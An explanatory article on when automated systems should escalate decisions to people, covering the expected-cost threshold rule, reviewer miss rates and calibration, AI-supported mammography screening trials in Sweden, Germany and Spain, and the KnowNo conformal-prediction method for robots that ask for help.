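# Adaptive human-in-the-loop systems: when an AI should ask a person, and whether this is becoming a standard

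## How a system decides whether to ask a human

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system in which a person must approve, correct or make a decision before it takes effect. An adaptive human-in-the-loop system decides case by case whether to involve a person. It considers how likely it is to be wrong and how serious an error would be, and it escalates (passes the decision to a human) only when the risk is high enough. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on large online platforms, where an algorithm filters out material that is easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Engineers have studied the choice between deciding and escalating since the 1950s, when the systems were machines that read printed characters. Today the question comes up mostly for AI agents, programs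 that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending payments or changing files.

For example, an online shop's refund agent might receive two claims, one for $20 for a broken mug and another for $5,000 for office chairs that never arrived. The agent finds both claims valid and could pay either immediately.

The shop could have a person approve every payment through an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. No money would leave without a person's approval, but a clerk who answers hundreds of prompts a day about broken mugs may stop reading them. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

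Or the shop could set fixed risk tiers, classes of actions that share one approval rule because their possible harm is similar. Claims under $100 would go through automatically, and larger ones would wait for the clerk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a general version of this. A first set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second allows low-risk ones, and the rest go to a human. The designer sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, regardless of how sure the agent is of a particular action.

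In the remaining design, adaptive human involvement, the agent estimates how likely its decision on each claim is to be correct and asks the clerk when that estimate is too low for the amount at stake.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, reports that most production systems include points where an operator can inspect, approve or redirect the agent's actions. That includes both systems where a clerk approves everything and systems where the agent weighs each claim to decide whether to ask. The finding therefore doesn't show whether the second design is becoming accepted practice, or whether it should.

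### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is correct. Let *L* be the loss if the decision is wrong, including the difficulty of undoing it. Let *c* be the cost of a human review, and assume for now that the reviewer catches every error.

If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking costs *c* every time. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, which rearranges to

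*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the threshold, the confidence below which the system escalates.

Suppose a review takes $5 worth of the clerk's time, and paying an invalid claim costs the shop the full amount paid. The confidence threshold for paying without a review is then 1 − 5/20, or 75%, for the $20 mug and 1 − 5/5,000, or 99.9%, for the $5,000 chairs. An agent that is 95% sure both claims are valid should pay for the mug, because the expected loss of $1 is less than the $5 review, but should ask about the chairs, because the expected loss is $250. If the shop could recover nine tenths of a wrongly paid sum, the loss from wrongly paying for the chairs would fall to $500 and the threshold to 99%.

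The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who looked for the best character-reading machine and gave separate weights to errors, rejections (cases the machine declines to read) and correct readings. In 1970 he published the optimum rule for rejecting a case and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the model that assigns penalties to errors and rejections. In the textbook version, the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, so the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

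In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) applied the rule to language-model agents. They proved that 1 − *c*/*L* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. They set the cost of an error at four times that of a review, which gives a 75% threshold, as in the mug example, but the thresholds they measured in actual models varied widely.

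A fixed tier applies the same rule with less information. Suppose the shop knows that its agent gets 98% of claims right, but not which ones. Putting *p* = 98% into the rule for every claim gives a break-even amount of *c*/(1 − *p*), or $250, so the agent pays claims below $250 and asks a person about larger ones. Deciding case by case can do better than a tier set at this amount only if, among claims of the same size, the agent's confidence separates the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

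### Reviewers who miss errors

The derivation assumed that a clerk who looks at a bad claim always spots it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build this assumption into their model by defining the correct answer as whatever the human prefers. Real reviewers can be wrong because they get tired and show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Let *d* be the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The rest, 1 − *d*, is the reviewer's miss rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a check lets through. Suppose also that the reviewer never refuses a valid claim. Asking now costs the review fee plus the errors that slip past, and it beats acting when

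*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*,

which simplifies to

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the threshold as much as halving the stakes would. With *d* = 0.5, the mug's threshold drops from 75% to 50%, and the chairs' from 99.9% to 99.8%.

When stakes are low, a weak reviewer should see far fewer cases. If the clerk catches a quarter of the errors or less, the mug claim is never worth reviewing, because even if a $20 error were certain, the review would save at most $5 on average, which is no more than it costs. When stakes are high, a weak reviewer hardly changes the threshold for asking but prevents much less of the loss. An agent that is 99% sure about the chairs faces an expected loss of $50, and a reviewer who catches half the errors (*d* = 0.5) still leaves $25 of it.

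Reviewers also sometimes block harmless actions. A check's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or escalates. If the clerk refuses a share *f* of valid claims, and each wrongful refusal costs the shop *F* in lost business, the threshold becomes (*dL* − *c*)/(*dL* + *fF*). With *f* at 5% and *F* at $20, the mug's threshold falls further, from 50% to about 45%.

If approval fatigue is real, *d* depends on how often the system asks, which none of these formulas takes into account. Suppose reviewing many mug claims lowers the clerk's catch rate from 0.5 to 0.3. Each review of a chair-sized claim at 99% confidence then prevents $15 of expected loss instead of $25. A needless prompt therefore costs more than the $5 counted for the review, because it also makes the clerk less likely to catch errors in other claims.

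Research on learning to defer trains models to take the human's skill into account when deciding whether to ask. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained models that could either make a prediction or pass the case to an outside decision-maker. They proved that the older reject option is a special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example. They give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A reject rule would send those uncertain cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. On illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass more often than its own uncertainty suggests. In their experiments, the deferring models made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both, although the decision-makers were simulated (one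 accurate, one biased and one inconsistent).

Mozannar and Sontag worked out the optimal policy when all errors are equally serious. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on this kind of example. A model that is 70% sure should keep the case if the expert gets such cases right 60% of the time, and hand it over if the expert gets 80% right. Their formulation also allows for a fee *c* for consulting the expert. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and each error causes a loss *L*, it follows that the model should hand over a case when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

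They also showed why training the model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. A model with limited capacity will spread that capacity over all the cases, including those the expert handles perfectly. It would do better to specialise in the cases the expert gets wrong.

All of this requires data about the human, and few designers seem to collect it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human in any form. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. The meta-analysis covers human-AI combinations in general and does not measure escalation directly, but its results give little support for assuming that *d* equals 1.

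### When the confidence is wrong

The rule treats *p* as known, but a real agent has only its confidence, which is its own estimate of the probability that its decision is correct. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

An overconfident agent effectively uses a lower confidence threshold than its designer set. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent overstates its chance of being right by a constant μ, a threshold of τ has the same effect as one of τ − μ. They also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

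How much the bias costs depends on the stakes. If the refund agent overstates its confidence by five percentage points, it will pay for the mug at a true probability of 70%, where the expected loss is $6 and a review would have cost $5. It will pay for the chairs at a true probability of 94.9%, where the expected loss is $255. The same bias therefore costs the shop up to $1 on the mug and up to $250 on the chairs. An underconfident agent does less damage, since an unnecessary question wastes at most the $5 fee, plus any effect on the clerk's attention.

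*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposed fixing this by using a separate threshold for each class of data.

The problem is larger with language models. Moghaddam and Alipour report that models prompted to express their confidence skew strongly towards overconfidence. Agents raise a further difficulty because they act in long sequences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be well calibrated at every step but badly calibrated about the run as a whole.

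An agent's confidence in each step, even when accurate, is not enough to determine how reliable the whole run is. For example, an agent may take ten steps and correctly rate each one 99% sure. If the errors are independent, about 90% of its runs contain no error. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, up to 99% of its runs contain none. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

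Even perfect calibration is not enough for choosing which claims to escalate. An agent that rates every claim at 98% and gets 98% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling claims apart, so the shop might as well use the $250 tier. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a related result for cascades, in which one model passes its hard cases to another, that plain confidence thresholds suffice only under restrictive conditions.

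### What nobody can verify at high stakes

The shop can easily check whether its agent's confidence is accurate for mugs. This is harder for chairs, because the shop needs a lot of claims to establish that the agent errs no more than once in 1,000.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* cases produce no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for a small *q* gives roughly 3/*n*. The shop therefore needs about 3,000 claims without an error to confirm an error rate of at most 0.1%, or about 4,700 claims if one error turns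 up.

The tolerable error rate is *c*/*L*, so the number of clean cases comes to about 3*L*/*c*. It grows in direct proportion to the stakes.

| Claim | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer catches half | Error-free cases needed to confirm the perfect-reviewer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 50% | about 11 |
| $200 | 97.5% | 95% | about 120 |
| $5,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | about 3,000 |
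| $50,000 | 99.99% | 99.98% | about 30,000 |

Serious actions also tend to be rare. A shop that receives 50 chair-sized claims a year would need 60 years to collect the 3,000 it needs. Even then, those claims would be a poor guide to future ones if fraudsters had learned in the meantime what the agent accepts. The shop could also use evidence from its small claims if it assumed that the agent errs equally often on claims of every size, but the agent may err more often on large claims because forgers have more reason to fake them.

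Until the count is complete, a person has to check every large claim. For grave actions, the confidence often remains unverified, so the rule becomes "always ask". This is one good reason for fixed tiers. A company that sends every large payment to a human may understand the cost rule but have concluded that it cannot establish *p*.

Even if the system always asks, much of the loss still occurs when the reviewer has a low *d*. If the remaining loss is too high, the designer has to reduce the stakes, for example by forbidding the action or running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach.

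Several recent designs for agents put confidence and tiers side by side without weighing one against the other:

- *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes agents that run on their own until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold.
- Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the agent escalate if its confidence is low, if the action is irreversible, or if it would go over budget.
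- Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, name large financial or operational impact, low confidence, unfamiliar cases and compliance rules.
- *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reserves human authorisation for actions that are high-risk or low-confidence. Cheng and Cheng had proposed a "Three-Pillar Model" in earlier work, so these last two probably count as one voice.

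In each of them, a single trigger is enough to escalate a case. Suppose the shop escalates any claim below 90% confidence and any claim above $1,000. The clerk then reviews a mug claim at 85%, where the expected loss is only $3, but not a $900 claim at 95%, where it is $45. For the chairs, the trigger list and the cost rule agree. The list is easy to audit, and nobody has to put a dollar figure on every possible error. But it is cruder than the cost rule because it doesn't weigh confidence against stakes.

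### Three reasons to involve a person

An agent may need a person to catch its errors, but also to supply information that only the person has or to make a decision the agent has no authority to make. The refund agent might misread a receipt. It might not know that a manager promised the customer a refund over the phone. Or company policy might require a manager to approve payments above $1,000, however clear the claim.

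Using confidence to decide when to ask a person addresses the risk of error, but only part of the problem of missing information. If the customer mentions the phone call and the agent finds no record of it, the agent's confidence should drop, and the cost rule will then send the claim to someone who can find out. But if the customer doesn't mention the call, the agent may refuse the claim with high confidence, because everything it can see supports refusal.

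Sometimes the missing information is what the person wants. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a rule for this situation and describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program Outlook that used it. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. Its text classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

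Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when the user does not, and weighted each value by the estimated probability of that case. In an invented example with values from 0 to 1, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants an appointment and 0.9 if not, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7, and going ahead is worth 1 and 0. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and about 78%, and going ahead is best above that.

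So LookOut does nothing at the bottom of the scale, where the refund agent asks. Ignoring an e-mail does little harm, whereas a refund claim needs an answer. The threshold for acting also rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm. Users could set the two thresholds by hand, though Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies some judgement about harms and benefits. A shop's choice of a $100 tier implies the same kind of judgement.

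The calculation does not cover whether the agent has the authority to act. Even if an agent is certain, and right, that the chairs never arrived, it is not allowed to pay without a manager's approval if the policy requires it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing the decision to a higher authority, which can be a person, an agent with wider permissions or an external workflow, and stopping execution until the answer arrives. The decision must also reach the right person. In Cheng and Cheng's example, a financial approval needs a manager in a particular reporting line, while a compliance question goes to a designated officer.

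How to interpret a record of approvals depends on why the system asked. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent could safely take them alone. That inference is reasonable if the person was asked to check for errors and read each request carefully, but someone who approved requests out of fatigue would leave the same record. If a manager was asked to authorise payments, a long run of approvals shows that the manager found the agent's proposals acceptable, but it does not give the agent permission to pay without authorisation.

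## Breast cancer screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists read a scan

Researchers in Sweden tested adaptive human involvement in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women attending breast cancer screening. The software never decides a case alone, unlike the shop's refund agent, because a radiologist reads every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The software's risk score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too.

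### Why two radiologists read each scan

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Germany, the two radiologists work independently, and a consensus conference discusses the scan if either finds it suspicious. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. If a scan still looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests.

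The second reading finds few additional cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for about 2,300 extra readings. Radiologists are also scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028.

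According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan.

The great majority of women screened have no breast cancer, so radiologists spend most second readings on healthy women. If software could identify the scans likely to show cancer, a programme could use second readings only for those.

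### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The trial is called MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all its participants. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out. Once a woman's images were ready, a random-number generator assigned her to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The women and the staff who took the images did not know the assignments. The radiologists did, but they rolled a die before each session to determine which group they would read.

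In the AI group, a scan went through these steps:

1. Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were to display only after reading the scan without them.
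4. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.
5. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could first refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting.

The program gave no score for 368 scans (0.7%), mostly because of software failures. These scans went to standard double reading, so a missing score led to more human attention.

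The risk score ranks scans by how suspicious they look. A 10 marks a scan as one of the most suspicious, but doesn't mean that cancer is likely. ScreenPoint had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score, though in the trial 7.2% scored 10. The rule has no separate measure of stakes, so it applies one threshold to every woman, as if a missed cancer were equally serious for all of them.

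Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each risk level among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of scans that two radiologists read contained 85% of the cancers found. One in 14 of those scans led to a cancer diagnosis. In the lowest-risk group, radiologists read about 5,000 scans per cancer found. If they had missed as many cancers there as they found, a second radiologist who caught all the missed ones would also have read about 5,000 scans per cancer.

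But the table counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so it cannot show how many they missed after the program gave a low score.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström and colleagues compared the two groups at the end of screening:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
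| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women, with 76 more cancers found and only seven more false positives. They did 44.2% fewer readings, counting consensus meetings.

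Lång and colleagues estimated, rather than measured, how much time this saved for the first 80,000 women. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. On that assumption, the AI group needed 4.6 months less of one radiologist's work.

The higher detection rate in MASAI is hard to interpret because the trial changed two things at once. The program reduced the number of readings, but it also showed radiologists the risk score and marked suspicious spots. Removing a second radiologist from more than nine scans in ten should not by itself reveal more cancers, so the gain more likely came from the help that the remaining radiologist received. The trial supports using both changes together, and a hospital that used the score only to cut readings could not expect the same result.

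The radiologists often overruled the program, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had flagged as the riskiest 1%, although their instructions favoured recall. Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, though they warned that over-reliance could grow with time. However, the false-positive rate can only show too much trust in high scores. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much may clear a woman who has cancer, and that error comes to light only when the cancer is diagnosed later.

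### Interval cancers as the test for missed disease

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

Researchers need to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to estimate the miss rate, because no clinic biopsies every woman it has cleared. The number of cancers found at screening is not enough to judge a programme, which can raise that number by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm while still missing dangerous ones. Fewer interval cancers would be better evidence that screening had caught disease in time.

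The MASAI researchers therefore made the interval-cancer rate their main outcome. Before the trial began, they decided to consider AI-supported screening no worse than double reading if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20% in that rate.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its target. However, the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%, so the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

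The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer tumours larger than 20 mm (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

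Finding more harmless tumours can raise sensitivity, because each one found at screening counts as a success. This is less worrying here because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts. Still, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, going by the published rates. Most of the additional tumours would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Data from later screening rounds are needed to show how many were dangerous cancers caught early.

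The interval-cancer rate is also an imprecise measure of how well radiologists read, because many of these tumours were invisible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). If that share also holds in Sweden, the standard group had about 0.55 visible misses per 1,000 women. The trial's confidence interval allows for an increase of up to 18% in all interval cancers. If worse reading caused all of that increase, visible misses would rise by almost 60%. The best estimate is a decrease, but the trial measures radiologists' own misses less precisely than it measures interval cancers overall.

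It is uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere, because all the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, where 16 mostly very experienced radiologists used one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more when it drops the second reading. However, the trial's funding came from the Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the government, not from the company that sells the software.

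The medical reception has been favourable. Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using the method in clinical practice. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, acknowledges that the fall in interval cancers was not significant, but still concludes that the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening.

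### Germany: "normal" labels and a warning for the radiologist

The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every scan and used software to influence how they read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose scans were read by 119 radiologists. The software came from the German company Vara, which is also one of the authors' affiliations.

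The software labels a scan "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it rates the scan highly unsuspicious. For scans it rates highly suspicious, it has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she judges it unsuspicious, a warning appears and shows her where to look. She must then reconsider and either accept or reject the suggestion. No warning appears if she has already found the scan suspicious.

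Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Warnings appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, and about one in eleven of all the warnings led to a diagnosis, which is a high yield. Another radiologist also read each scan and might have found some of these cancers anyway.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled "normal", 30 seconds on unlabelled scans and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the label and how much from obviously healthy scans being quick to read.

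After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. In situ cancers made up much of the increase. The rate of invasive cancers was 7.8% higher in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 4.3% lower to 21.3% higher.

PRAIM was an observational study and did not randomly assign women to groups. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and a scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. The two groups could therefore differ in which radiologists read the scans and in how difficult the scans were to read.

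The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group, given who read them and how the software rated them. The correction changed the results considerably. In the raw data, the AI group's detection rate was only slightly higher (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and its recall rate was clearly higher (44.5 against 38.4).

Eisemann and colleagues tested the method with a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so bias could still account for much of the 17.6% difference. The study reports only detection and recall, so it does not show whether women in the AI group later had fewer interval cancers.

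### Leaving some scans to the software

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports varying the amount of human attention but provides no evidence for removing the human. A program that clears scans by itself needs a different test, because no radiologist would catch the cancers it misses.

Google DeepMind (2023) developed CoDoC, an early proposal of this kind, with Google Research. CoDoC learns from past cases when an AI model's reading is more accurate than a clinician's, and uses this to choose between them. This makes it a form of learning to defer, unlike the MASAI rule. On past data from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration (a further review that settles disagreements), missed the same share of cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

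These results come from the developer and from scans that clinicians had already read. Google DeepMind itself called the setting hypothetical. Such a test cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases the system referred to them.

CoDoC does not appear to have been tested prospectively since. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google ran a mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service, without influencing the women's care. That study evaluated the system as a reader of scans, not CoDoC's rule for choosing between the AI and the clinician. The new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a new threshold. CoDoC would probably have the same problem, since it learns from past cases when to rely on the AI.

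Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to calculate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans labelled "normal", which made up 56.7% of the total. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in scans labelled "normal" would have been missed, about one per 7,700 of these scans.

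That figure may understate the loss. Radiologists in the control group, who could not see the label, found a cancer in one of about 4,300 such scans. At that rate, the loss would have been about 36 cancers instead of 20. The AI group's rate may have been lower because the label made radiologists less attentive, or because they used the AI viewer for easier scans.

A prospective study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk scans, and two radiologists with AI support read those with intermediate or high risk. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* describes the study, which used the company's own program. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the strategy spared radiologists from reading about two thirds of the scans. The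 detection rate rose by 15%, but the recall rate rose by nearly as much. Since the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same, false positives must also have risen by about 15%, whereas in MASAI they hardly changed.

But every scan in Córdoba also went through standard double reading, so no woman's result depended on the software alone. If radiologists found a cancer in a scan that the program had rated low-risk, the woman could still receive treatment. A clinic that left those scans unread would lose this protection and would learn of cancers the program had missed mainly when they appeared as interval cancers, up to two years later.

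## Robots that ask for help when several actions look plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that takes an error rate the designer considers tolerable and computes a cut-off that keeps to it. The cut-off in the Swedish trial did not come from a target error rate.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. They describe their method, KnowNo, as the first to use conformal prediction for planning with a language model. Language models often propose wrong steps with high confidence, and the instruction may also be ambiguous. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, choosing the metal one could start a fire.

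### How KnowNo sets its cut-off

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model for the correct letter and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a written-out sentence depends heavily on its length. In one simulated setting, the robot asked for help in every trial when it scored whole sentences, compared with 79% of trials when it scored letters.

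The cut-off comes from calibration tasks, for which people have already marked the correct action:

1. Collect the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400 per experiment, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.
2. For each task, subtract the model's score for the correct action from 1. A high result means that the model rated the correct action poorly.
3. Sort the *n* results from low to high. For a tolerated error rate ε, take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 tasks and ε = 15%, this is the 341st.
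4. Subtract that result from 1 to get the cut-off. If the 341st result is 0.80, the cut-off is 0.20.
5. In a new task, keep every option that scores at least the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and a third option 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.20, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the scores had been 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, it would have used the plastic bowl without asking.

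The method works because a new task from the same source as the 400 is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its chance of being in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In those cases the correct action passes the cut-off, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person.

This argument holds even when the model's confidence is inaccurate, unlike the cost rule. If a model often gives correct actions low scores, the cut-off falls, more options remain and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the task. With GPT-3.5, the robot still chose correct plans in 87% of kitchen tasks, above the 85% target, but had to ask for help in 86% of them. With Google's PaLM 2, it asked in 67%.

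For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration run by its lowest-scoring correct action and computes the cut-off from those scores. The guarantee then covers the whole run, whereas a separate guarantee for each step would let errors accumulate.

### Fewer questions, but still many

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with simpler methods, including Simple Set, which adds options from the highest score down until the scores reach a chosen total. This treats the model's scores as true probabilities. In two experiments with real robots, they tuned Simple Set to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo and then compared how often each method asked for help. One robot sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The other fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen.

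| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both experiments and cut requests for help by 14 percentage points. But it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. Much of this was because the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. In simulation, with a target of 85%, the robot asked in only 18% of trials when the instruction used unusual words, such as "cube" for a block. It asked in 69% when the direction was unclear and in 79% when the number of objects was unclear.

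In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of tasks, mainly because its arm carried out about 86% of its actions successfully. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and can carry out the action it chooses.

### An average over similar tasks

An 85% guarantee is an average across tasks, so the robot may almost always succeed on clear instructions but fail half the time on one kind of ambiguous instruction.

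In an example from Ren and colleagues, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, and did not ask. The person wanted this, but the researchers attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If one instruction in ten doesn't specify which drawer to use, the robot always picks the top one, and half of those people mean the other, the robot fails 5% of all tasks this way, well within a 15% error budget.

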